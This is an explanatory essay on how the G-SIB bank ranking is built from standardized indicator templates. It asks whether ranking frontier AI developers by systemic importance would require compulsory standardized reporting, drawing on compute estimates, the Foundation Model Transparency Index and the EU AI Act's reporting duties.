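# Standardized Indicator Reporting for an International Ranking of AI Developers

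## How banks' standard reports become a published ranking

Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, called global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The FSB is a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that the G20 countries set up in 2009. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements, designs the method and calculates the scores. A bank that moves up the ranking has to fund more of its business with its shareholders' money.

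A small number of companies now train the most capable AI models, and many other firms build products on those models. A public body might be able to rank these developers much as banks are ranked, by how much harm their failure or disruption would do to others. It would need figures defined the same way at every firm before anyone could debate the ranking's weights or cut-off. Banks report their figures each year on a standard form, which national supervisors check and the Basel Committee turns into scores.

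### Importance as a share of the total

Systemic importance is how much harm a firm's failure or disruption would do to others, regardless of how likely the failure is. A cautious bank with ample reserves can therefore top a list that leaves out a reckless bank because it is too small.

The harm a bank's failure would cause can't be observed in advance, so the Basel Committee uses the bank's share of activity as a stand-in. The Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) define thirteen indicators in five categories: size, ties to other financial firms, the difficulty of replacing the bank's services, the complexity of what it holds, and its business across borders. Each category makes up a fifth of the final score.

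| Category | Indicator | What it counts, roughly | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Everything the bank has lent, invested or promised | 20% |
| Interconnectedness | Intra-financial system assets | What other financial firms owe the bank | 6.67% |
| | Intra-financial system liabilities | What the bank owes other financial firms | 6.67% |
| | Securities outstanding | Shares, bonds and similar paper the bank has issued | 6.67% |
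| Substitutability | Payments activity | Payments the bank made during the year | 6.67% |
| | Assets under custody | Securities the bank keeps safe for clients | 6.67% |
| | Underwritten transactions | New share and bond issues the bank underwrote | 3.33% |
| | Trading volume | Securities the bank traded during the year | 3.33% |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | Face value of derivative contracts made off an exchange | 6.67% |
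| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | Securities the bank holds to trade or may sell | 6.67% |
| | Level 3 assets | Assets without an observable market price, which the bank values with models | 6.67% |
| Cross-border activity | Cross-jurisdictional claims | What debtors abroad owe the bank | 10% |
| | Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | What the bank owes creditors abroad | 10% |

The Committee adopted this version in July 2018 and first applied it in 2022, to figures from the end of 2021. The revision added trading volume to the indicators and required banks to count any insurance subsidiaries for some of them.

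The arithmetic for a single indicator is one division:

> indicator score = (the bank's value ÷ the total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

The total in the formula is the denominator. Multiplying by 10,000 expresses the share in basis points (hundredths of a percent), so a bank with 1% of the sample's activity scores 100.

In the Committee's hypothetical example, a bank has 40 billion euros of Level 3 assets, and the banks in the sample hold 1,000 billion in total. Forty divided by 1,000 is 0.04, which gives an indicator score of 400. The Committee scores the other twelve indicators the same way, except for trading volume, where it averages separate scores for fixed-income securities and for shares and other securities.

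Averaging within each category gives the invented bank 250 for size, 208 for interconnectedness, 392 for complexity and 62.5 for cross-border activity. Its substitutability score is much higher, at 868, because the bank holds a fifth of all the assets under custody in the sample and so gets 2,000 points on that indicator. The Committee caps only this category, at 500. With the cap, the five category scores average 282.5, which rounds to a final score of 283.

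A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list. The Committee sorts listed banks into buckets 100 points wide, each with its own capital requirement. The bank's score of 283 puts it in the second bucket. Without the cap, it would score 356 and fall in the third, where the requirement is half a percentage point higher. The ranking is mostly mechanical, but setting the cap required a judgment about how much dominance in custody should count.

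Because every score is a share, the scores on each indicator add up to 10,000. In a sample of 75 banks the average is 133, just above the cut-off, so a bank gets onto the list, roughly speaking, if it has more than an equal share of the world's large-bank business. The scores measure each bank's importance relative to the others, so if every bank in the sample doubled its activity, no score would change. An AI ranking on the same formula would also miss growth across the whole industry, which would be a larger drawback because AI is growing much faster than banking.

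### One figure on its way through the template

Following one number, such as the 40 billion euros of Level 3 assets, is the easiest way to see how a bank's score is calculated from its books.

The Committee first selects a sample made up of the 75 largest banks by total exposures, including insurance subsidiaries, and any bank that was a G-SIB the year before but has since fallen out of the top 75. Each bank in the sample gets an Excel workbook from its national supervisor, which may attach further instructions. The bank must use that copy and may not even paste the cells into a new workbook, because the Committee's secretariat has to merge dozens of these files and a shifted row would spoil the aggregation. For the same reason, every line has a permanent code. Level 3 assets, for example, keep the code GSIB1229 even if their line moves up or down the sheet in a later year.

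Banks must fill in the template's yellow cells. Green cells are for data that banks supply on a best-efforts basis or for optional comments, and the supervisor fills in the red cells. Besides the components of the thirteen indicators, the template includes "ancillary" items, such as revenue, and "memorandum" items, neither of which is used in the formula. Banks may report memorandum items on a best-efforts basis, which lets the Committee collect rougher data without lowering the standard for the data used in the formula.

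What the 40 billion covers depends on the reporting perimeter, the rule that determines which of the hundreds of companies in a large banking group count as part of the reporting firm. The basic principle is consolidation, in which the group adds up the figures for all its offices and subsidiaries line by line and removes whatever they owe one another. In the Committee's illustration, a bank has 40 euros of assets and its insurance subsidiary has 20, for a total of 60. But the bank's 40 includes a stake of 3 in the subsidiary and a loan of 1 to it, and 3 of the subsidiary's 20 are dealings with the parent. The group subtracts these 7 euros to avoid double counting and reports 53.

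The perimeter also varies by indicator. For size, interconnectedness, over-the-counter derivatives and Level 3 assets, the group counts its insurance subsidiaries in full. For payments, custody, underwriting, trading and the cross-border items, it uses the perimeter of its ordinary capital rules, where an insurer may count only as the value of the parent's investment. Two indicators from the same bank can therefore cover slightly different sets of companies, but this does not harm the ranking as long as every bank switches perimeter for the same indicators.

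Much of the template defines boundaries of this sort. For the interconnectedness indicators, a "financial institution" includes insurers, hedge funds, pension funds and state-owned commercial banks, but excludes central banks and stock exchanges. When a bank lends to a firm that lends onward, it reports only the firm it dealt with directly. Banks count promises of credit toward total exposures at a fixed fraction of their face value, from 10% for a credit line that the bank can cancel at any time to 100% for the firmest commitments. A bank with 100 billion euros of unused, freely cancellable credit lines therefore adds 10 billion to its exposures. The figures from 75 banks can be added together only if every bank uses the same fractions and boundaries, though other choices could be defended.

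Level 3 assets are a stock, a quantity that exists on a given day, so the bank reports its holding at the end of the financial year closest to December 2025. Payments, underwriting and trading are flows, so the bank reports their totals over the twelve months before that date. Banks report in the currency their supervisor has chosen, and the Committee publishes the exchange rates for converting the results to euros.

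The workbook checks the numbers a bank enters. A negative number where none is allowed brings up the message "No negatives please", and text in a data cell brings up "No text please". Other checks test whether entries are logically consistent. For instance, a bank may offset certain short positions against its shareholdings in other financial firms, and the sheet flags an offset larger than the holding. These checks catch typing errors and contradictions within the sheet, but they don't catch a plausible number that is wrong. This is one reason the Committee also expects each bank to have an internal process for validating every item.

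Banks use two flags to mark estimates and confirmed zeros. If a bank lacks exact data on part of its Level 3 assets, it can supply an estimate, but it must select "Estimated value" from a dropdown menu and explain its method in the comments. If it has none of the assets in question, it enters zero and selects "Confirmed zero". It cannot leave the cell empty, because the formulas produce no indicator value when a component is missing. The flags let a supervisor distinguish measured figures from estimates and real zeros from oversights, which would be impossible from the numbers alone.

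The definitions need updating from time to time. For the end-2025 exercise, the Committee dropped several secondary items, including payments in Brazilian reais, Norwegian kroner and Russian roubles. It also announced that payments in Swedish kronor will no longer count towards the payments indicator from the end-2026 exercise. These changes are small and banks learn of them in advance, so figures stay roughly comparable from year to year.

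### The confidential layer and the public layer

Each bank sends its finished workbook to its national supervisor, which forwards the raw data to the Committee's secretariat. Neither the Committee nor the secretariat takes data directly from banks. Banks also take questions about definitions to their supervisor, which consults the secretariat where necessary so that banks in different countries get the same answer.

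The secretariat keeps the raw data confidential. A small working group of the Committee's Policy and Standards Group sees them with the banks' names attached, so that reviewers can query an odd figure from a particular bank. The confidential data cover the complete template: every component, the ancillary and memorandum items, the flags and the comments.

Banks must publish much less than they report. The Basel Committee's *Macroprudential supervisory measures*, the rulebook chapter on these disclosures, requires a bank to publish at least the thirteen indicator values, with both halves of trading volume (in the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027). This applies to banks with more than 200 billion euros of total exposures, banks that were G-SIBs the year before, and banks that an authority has chosen to add to the sample. They must publish within four months of the end of the financial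 year, but a bank that crosses the 200 billion line for the first time has until July at the latest.

The reporting threshold may rise. The Basel Committee (2026) opened a consultation on the G-SIB method on 16 October 2026, and Walker (2026) counted 24 banks that would no longer have to report if the threshold rose to 350 billion euros.

What a bank publishes must match what it gave its supervisor. In the template, the bank enters the exact web address of its disclosure, including the page number if the figures are part of a longer document. National authorities may order their banks to publish the full breakdown, and a bank may also choose to do so. The total of 40 billion euros in Level 3 assets is therefore public everywhere, but the bank's comments on how it arrived at that total are public only in some places.

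The Basel Committee publishes supporting data on the day the list appears. In 2025 these data included the denominators, the bucket thresholds and the thirteen indicator values of every bank in the sample (FSB, 2025). The Committee's web page on the method, *Global systemically important banks* (2025), also links to a dashboard of scores going back to 2014. An outsider can divide each published value by its denominator and arrive at the same score as the Committee. The formula uses only the thirteen totals, so outsiders can check the ranking even though the components of those totals stay private.

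### Gaps and corrections

Participation in parts of the exercise is voluntary in some jurisdictions. The Committee says it expects high participation, and if a bank does not take part, its supervisor must estimate the missing values from public information. A bank that withholds its Level 3 figure therefore still gets a score and is still included in the denominator. These estimates depend on the detailed accounts that large banks publish for other reasons. Where firms publish little, a supervisor would have much less to estimate from.

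Filling the gap or correcting a figure also affects other banks' scores, because every bank's figure is divided by the same sample total. Suppose a second bank discovers that it left out 100 billion euros of Level 3 assets. The correction raises the sample total from 1,000 billion to 1,100 billion. The invented bank still holds 40 billion, but its indicator score drops from 400 to 364. Level 3 assets carry a fifteenth of the total weight, so its final score falls by about 2.4 points, from 282.5 to 280.1.

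The bank in this example stays in the second bucket, so its extra capital requirement does not change. A bank with the same holding and a final score of 331 would fall to 329 and move from the third bucket to the second. Its extra capital requirement would drop from 2% to 1.5%, although nothing about the bank had changed. An error in the other direction raises the other banks' scores. A March 2024 Basel Committee consultation paper made this point about window dressing, the practice of shrinking one's figures around the reporting date. A bank that lowers its own score this way raises the scores of banks that do not.

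Corrections have a deadline because one bank's late correction can affect every bank's score. In the end-2025 exercise, a bank that restated its public figures had to send a revised template to the secretariat, through its supervisor, by 31 July 2026. Corrections that met the deadline went into the official calculation. The Committee asks banks that make later corrections to keep the old values public, so that anyone can still check how the score was calculated. The official figures may therefore contain a known error for a year, but a ranking that kept changing would be worse because it determines capital requirements.

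### From scores to the 2026 list

Once the denominators are fixed, the secretariat can calculate the scores. In the previous round, the Basel Committee (2025) approved the results on 2 October 2025 and passed them to the FSB, which published its list on 27 November.

In exceptional cases, the authorities can use their judgement to place a bank in a bucket that does not match its score, for reasons the thirteen indicators do not capture. The ancillary items in the template exist partly to inform this judgement. The FSB and the relevant supervisors make the final decision in consultation with the Committee. The confidential data are therefore used for more than quality control, and an outsider who recalculates the scores may find a bank in a bucket that its score alone does not explain.

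The FSB published the latest list on 25 November 2026, using end-of-2025 figures. It contains the same 29 banks as the year before. Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reported that BNP Paribas rose from the second bucket to the third and the Japanese bank MUFG dropped from the second to the first. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio published the full list in *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

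| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

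The percentages are shares of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The top bucket is intentionally empty, to discourage banks from growing. If a bank reached it, the Committee would add a sixth bucket above it with a requirement of 4.5%.

A listed bank must hold this extra capital, keep enough debt and equity that can absorb losses if it fails, plan with its supervisors for an orderly wind-down, and meet stricter expectations for its risk management and internal controls.

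The FSB and the Committee produce the ranking, and national authorities give it legal force. Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026) reports that the French supervisor wrote to BNP Paribas to confirm its place in the third bucket and a buffer of 2% from 1 January 2028. The Federal Reserve sets the buffer for the American banks on the list. According to Portfolio, a bank that moves to a lower bucket may in principle use the lower requirement at once, though its national authority can delay the relief.

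The process is slow. The Committee issued the instructions in January 2026 for figures dated December 2025. Banks with a December year-end published theirs by the end of April, corrections closed in July, and the list came out in November. The higher requirement for BNP Paribas begins two years after the date of the figures behind it. The delay is manageable for banks, apparently because the list is stable. Its membership has not changed since 2023. A list of AI developers on the same timetable could easily describe an industry that had already changed substantially.

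### Terms from the AI industry

Applying this to AI requires a few terms that have no equivalent in banking. A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the work used to make a model, and inference compute is the work used to run it afterwards, each time someone gives it a question or a task.

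A finished model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Many developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request over the network to computers that the developer or a cloud partner operates, and receives the model's answer. Other developers release open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Developers can count the requests to APIs they run themselves, but they have no direct way of knowing how many people run downloaded copies of their models.

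## Whether a ranking of AI developers needs mandatory, standardized reports

The bank ranking starts from a form that large banks fill in for their supervisors. AI developers have no equivalent international form, and private groups rank them anyway. Reporting is therefore a precondition for an official ranking only if something specific goes wrong without it. The argument that it does has four premises:

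1. A ranking can compare firms only on quantities that have the same definition at every firm.
2. A score that is a share of a total needs a figure from every large firm.
3. Developers do not publish such figures unprompted.
4. Outside estimates are too uncertain to carry legal consequences.

If all four premises hold, a ranking that triggers legal duties needs standardized, compulsory reports. Premises 1 and 2 are mostly arithmetic. Premises 3 and 4 describe the industry today, so better disclosure or better estimates could make either false.

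### One definition for every firm

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates how much computing capacity the largest American developers have. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) expresses this capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that could do the same number of 8-bit operations per second.

Developers can report in the same unit and still count different things. OpenAI and Anthropic both let cloud companies sell access to their models. Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked 20% of the revenue and paid for none of the computing. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounts, so its figure for Anthropic includes this cloud-hosted use and its figure for OpenAI probably doesn't.

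On that basis, which counts cloud-hosted use for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had 1.19 million, a ratio of about 1.5. Excluding cloud-hosted use for both companies raises the ratio to about 1.6, because such use was roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total. The ratio could reach 1.8 if cloud-hosted use were counted for both, since Epoch AI's high estimate for the Microsoft-hosted use of OpenAI's models is a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. The mixed treatment therefore makes the two companies look closer than either consistent rule would.

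Which parts of a company the report covers matters even more. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, of which its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used 1.58 million. Google would therefore come just behind OpenAI in a ranking of labs, but would have about twice OpenAI's capacity in a ranking of whole companies. The company ranking would also count some chips twice, because Google rents part of its fleet to Anthropic.

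Premise 1 looks safe, but it doesn't follow that firms have to report, because an outsider can choose one definition and apply it to every firm. Epoch AI lacks the data to do this for cloud-hosted use. It has only a rough upper estimate of how much computing Microsoft devotes to OpenAI's models.

### When one firm stays silent

Suppose four developers run 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of computing, and the second does not report.

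| Developer | Units | Share if all report | Share if B is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40% | 57% |
| B | 30 | 30% | No score |
| C | 20 | 20% | 29% |
| D | 10 | 10% | 14% |

Without B, the denominator drops from 100 to 70, and every remaining share goes up. The order of the other three does not change, so a list that showed only the order would lose only B. But if extra duties applied from 25%, they would apply to C even though C had not changed, and they would not apply to B, which is larger.

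Even a poor estimate of a missing figure removes most of the error. If the compiler (the body that gathers the figures and calculates the scores) knew only that B had between 20 and 45 units, A's share would lie between 35% and 44%, and C's would stay below 25%. Bank supervisors fill gaps in much the same way. Premise 2 is therefore slightly too strong. The formula needs a figure for every large firm, but the source of that figure matters less. Figures for small firms matter less still. If D were the firm that didn't report, instead of B, A's share would rise only to 44%.

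A ranking could also avoid the problem by using amounts instead of shares, since a firm's position relative to a fixed threshold doesn't depend on what its rivals report. But someone has to keep moving the threshold as the industry grows. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds in FLOP or in users as imperfect but often necessary, and advises governments to plan for revising them.

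China is currently the largest gap in the data for a ranking by share. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only developers based in the United States. A companion dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, groups all Chinese companies' chips together and leaves out smuggled ones. Calculating worldwide shares from these estimates would overstate every American developer's share.

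### What developers publish on their own

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on premise 3. The index is an annual scorecard for companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use.

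The team asked 23 companies to write reports against the indicators, and seven did. The team compiled reports for six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public material, and left the other ten without a score. Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. They settled the rest by discussion, and companies then had a chance to object or add information.

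The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. These scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 2025 indicators are new, only nine carried over unchanged, and the team deliberately made some of the others stricter. The group of companies also changed. However, some disclosure did disappear. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave a training compute figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025.

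A ranking by systemic importance would depend mainly on the indicators for compute and usage, which are among the least disclosed. The average score on the nine compute indicators was 26%, compared with 17% on an older set of questions in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). IBM and Writer scored 100% and were the only companies to disclose how much compute their final training run used. The other eleven companies together earned 12 of 99 possible points, with none going to OpenAI or Anthropic. Seven of the 12 points were for naming the company that supplies their computing.

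Most of the firms that do publish are not the ones such a ranking would be about. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, while OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

Companies averaged 25% on usage data, and none published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Even a high score may not mean that a company published figures, because under the 2025 rules it can earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that holds it. IBM and Writer, which sell to other businesses, both explain that they lack data on how intensively those customers use their models. This is probably how Writer scored 100% on usage data.

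So far this supports premise 3, but the word "unprompted" matters because companies disclosed more when asked. In 2024, the team asked companies for standardized reports for the first time, and 14 submitted them. On average, each company made new information public on 16.6 indicators, and several revealed their training FLOP for the first time. A standard form can evidently get companies to disclose information without a legal requirement. But only half as many companies took part the next year. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

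Concern for their reputation seems to make companies only partly open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but have little to gain from reaching the top. They also point to copyright lawsuits, which discourage openness about training data, and to the view that computing infrastructure is a competitive advantage.

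Bommasani and colleagues similarly find "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. Rishi Bommasani also leads the transparency index, so the two findings are not independent.

### How far outside estimates go

Developers release some information about their size, usually for investors. OpenAI has said how much electrical power its computing uses. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI builds its estimates from disclosures like these.

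| Developer | Central estimate, end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's estimated chip stock and an assumed share for the lab |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's estimated chip stock and an assumed share for the lab |
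| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company statements, filings and satellite images |

For each developer, Epoch AI gives every uncertain input a range, draws many random combinations of inputs and calculates a result from each. The central estimate is the middle result, and the range around it covers the middle 90% of results. For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts and assumes that the company's mix of chips matches what Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. It then divides the power by what each type of chip draws and converts the chips to H100-equivalents.

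A second method, which starts from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gives a close estimate of 1.64 million for the same date. For the end of 2024, however, the two methods give 384,000 and 506,000, a gap of almost a third.

The estimate for Anthropic rests on a competitor's claim. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Outsiders can't tell whether this is because Anthropic grew late in the year, paid less for its chips, or accounts for costs differently. For Meta, it is hard to estimate how much of the company's computing fleet its AI lab uses and how much is used to recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI assumes the lab uses between 33% and 80%, an assumption it calls "vibe-sy".

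SpaceXAI has by far the narrowest range, partly because it owns most of its computing, at two large sites that satellites can photograph. Its parent company, SpaceX, also went public in 2026, and the law required it to file a prospectus with details of both sites, which left outsiders much less to guess about SpaceXAI's capacity.

When the estimates are converted to shares, uncertainty about one firm affects every firm's share. On the central estimates, OpenAI has 28% of the five developers' combined computing capacity. Its share rises to 31% if DeepMind's capacity is at the bottom of its estimated range and falls to 24% if it is at the top. The difference is nearly 700 points on the basis-point scale that the Basel Committee uses for a single indicator. If computing capacity carried the 20% weight that size has for banks, OpenAI's final score would move by about 135 points, which is more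 than the width of a bucket. A list of five developers would presumably have wider buckets than a sample of 75 banks, but uncertainty about one firm could still change the bucket of another firm near a boundary.

These estimates count the chips available to a developer, not how much it uses them. They also don't include training compute for individual models, so they can't be used to determine how much compute went into training the closed models of 2026. The estimates stop at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026, although developers' compute has clearly changed since then. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with around 280,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

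### The case for ranking without reports

A ranking may not need mandatory, standardized reports, since two existing indexes did not depend on a law requiring them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, grades developers in its AI Safety Index using public material and company surveys. The transparency index scores even companies that refuse to cooperate.

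Gathering public material is also getting easier. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, for each company, the agent found information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators and missed information that the team had found on 8. It sometimes returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check its results.

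A useful ranking also doesn't need exact numbers. The FSB's list sorts banks into buckets and doesn't rank them within a bucket. Epoch AI's ranges for capacity are wide, but SpaceXAI's lies entirely below those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Even where ranges overlap, the order may be clear. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had more capacity than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025. Epoch AI also published its end-2025 estimates in September 2026, two months before the FSB published a list of banks based on figures from the same date.

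This argument strongly supports a public list in broad tiers. It gives weaker support to the claim that existing rankings are enough, because they don't measure systemic importance. The transparency index measures how much a company discloses. IBM leads it with 95 points, while OpenAI, which has the largest fleet in Epoch AI's estimates, scores 35. The AI Safety Index grades how well a company manages risk, which affects how likely it is to cause harm. Systemic importance does not depend on that likelihood, so a developer whose models run inside thousands of hospitals and banks could earn the best safety grade and still belong at the top of the list.

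Epoch AI's estimates measure a developer's size only by its compute. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, which customers would not immediately miss if it stopped. Reliance on a developer depends more on its users and the products built on its models, and much less public material is available about these. The AI agent can do little to fill this gap, since it added at most one finding per company on the indicators about resources, including compute. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the close reading that documents about resources require, though there may have been little to find.

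### A public list and a list with duties

How precise the estimates need to be depends on where a law sets its threshold. Suppose a law imposed extra duties on every developer with more than 0.5 million H100-equivalents. All five developers would have been above that threshold at the end of 2025, even at the bottom of their ranges, and a regulator could reasonably have relied on the estimates. With a threshold of 1 million, OpenAI and DeepMind would have been above it and SpaceXAI below, but the ranges for Anthropic and Meta would have included it. Setting the threshold in a gap between developers would help only temporarily, because their totals change. By the middle of 2026, SpaceXAI had grown to around 1.1 million.

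Premise 4 is therefore true near a cut-off and mostly false far from one. A share-based ranking with several buckets has many cut-offs, and with so few firms, the denominator is sensitive to each firm.

A regulator might get around this by publishing its estimates and letting firms correct them, which is roughly how the transparency index works. After seeing their first scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated information on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their average score rose by 9.71 points. But a higher score is better on that index, so companies had good reason to point out what the team had missed. On a list that brings extra duties, a firm would object if its estimate was too high but keep quiet if it was too low. The estimates for the quiet firms would drift downwards, and their rivals' shares would go up. The regulator could prevent this only by requiring firms to answer,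 and to answer truthfully, which amounts to mandatory reporting.

Premise 1 holds for any kind of ranking, and premise 2 holds for rankings by share if a decent estimate counts as a figure. Premise 3 holds in a weaker form, since developers publish some information about their size, but rarely the same information. Together with premise 4, these findings make compulsory, standardized reports necessary for a ranking that assigns duties based on fine differences between firms. A public list in two or three tiers could work without them. It would need one definition for all firms and honestly stated error ranges, and for now it would probably have to rely on computing capacity alone.

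A rough ranking could also come first and help bring about the reports. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with climate reporting. Companies first disclosed emissions in inconsistent formats, outside researchers collected and compared the disclosures, a common framework followed in 2017, and governments later made reporting mandatory. The paper places disclosure of AI risks at the start of the same path. It found that 32% of the world's 100 largest listed companies publicly acknowledged no AI risk. However, the study covers statements about risk, and companies may guard figures on compute and users more closely.

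## What AI laws already require developers to report

Several laws already require AI developers to report to public authorities. A ranking modeled on the one for banks would need five things from those reports: annual figures, the same definitions at every firm, company-wide totals, coverage of all large developers, and legal permission to share the figures abroad. Legislators wrote these laws mostly to address dangerous models rather than important companies. As a result, developers usually report when a model crosses a threshold or something goes wrong, and their reports cover that model or event.

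### Notifying the EU of a large model

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Its rules on general-purpose models apply to every "provider", a company that develops such a model, or has one developed for it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

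The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The term describes what a model can do and the damage that might follow, not the developer's importance, despite its resemblance to "systemic importance".

*Article 52*, on the European Commission's website, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or once the provider knows that it will. The notification must contain enough information to show that the model exceeds the threshold, but it doesn't have to show by how much. The Commission says in its FAQ that it expects providers to estimate total training compute before a large training run begins, since they have to reserve the computers in advance. The reported figure may therefore be a forecast.

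Providers notify the Commission once per model. The Commission treats as one model all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data), even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. A developer with five products from one run would therefore send one notification. This makes sense for supervising risk, but the number of notifications is a poor measure of company size. Smaller models need no notification, and the figure leaves out inference compute.

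The FLOP figures are also only partly comparable. Providers may estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware they used, but they share some rules on what to include. For example, they must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless those data are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the older model that generated them. Two developers following these rules should get roughly comparable figures, though less uniform than those of banks.

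The 10²⁵ threshold may also change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review. A higher threshold would reduce the number of notifications even if the companies did not change.

### User numbers without a duty to file them

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Two of these criteria, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users, are close to what a ranking by systemic importance would measure. The Commission presumes that a model's reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

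The Commission can base a decision on these user criteria, but they do not require providers to report user numbers. Once a model has crossed the compute threshold, the Commission has little reason to count its users, because the model already has the status. The user criteria therefore probably matter least for the largest developers.

Even if the Commission collected the numbers, they would need adjusting before anyone could use them to rank companies. A business with 50,000 employees and one with five could each count as one registered business user. The presumption also covers only businesses in the EU, and adding user numbers across a developer's models would double-count customers who use more than one. User numbers do matter under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT under it.

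### A detailed form that stays at the company

The most detailed figures in the EU system are in the technical documentation. Annex XI of the AI Act lists what it must contain, including the model's energy consumption. Providers must keep the documentation current and give it to the AI Office on request. Open-weight models are exempt if they meet certain conditions and pose no systemic risk.

A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission accepted in 2025, turns these duties into a standard form. The *Model Documentation Form* resembles the Basel template in some ways. It sets units, specifies precision and shows which authority may see which item:

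| Item | What the AI Office may request | What national authorities may request |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | FLOP, to the nearest power of ten |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days | One of four ranges, from under 1 month to over 6 |
| Model size | Number of parameters, to two significant figures | One of eight ranges |
| Energy for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |
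| Inference compute | FLOP for a benchmark task, to two significant figures | The same |

Parameters are essentially a model's weights. Firms that build products on the model also receive parts of the form, including the size range, but not the compute or energy figures.

The inference item is of limited use for a ranking because it doesn't measure how much a developer's model is used. The provider picks a task and reports how much computing it takes on stated hardware. Suppose a developer reports 5.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for generating 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one after another. That is 5.1 × 10¹² FLOP per token. If the model generates 10¹⁵ tokens in a year, running it takes about 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A rival whose model needs as much computing per token but generates a tenth as many tokens uses a tenth as much. Both developers could report the same figure, because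 the form has no field for the total number of tokens generated. It also has no fields for users, revenue or the chips available to the company.

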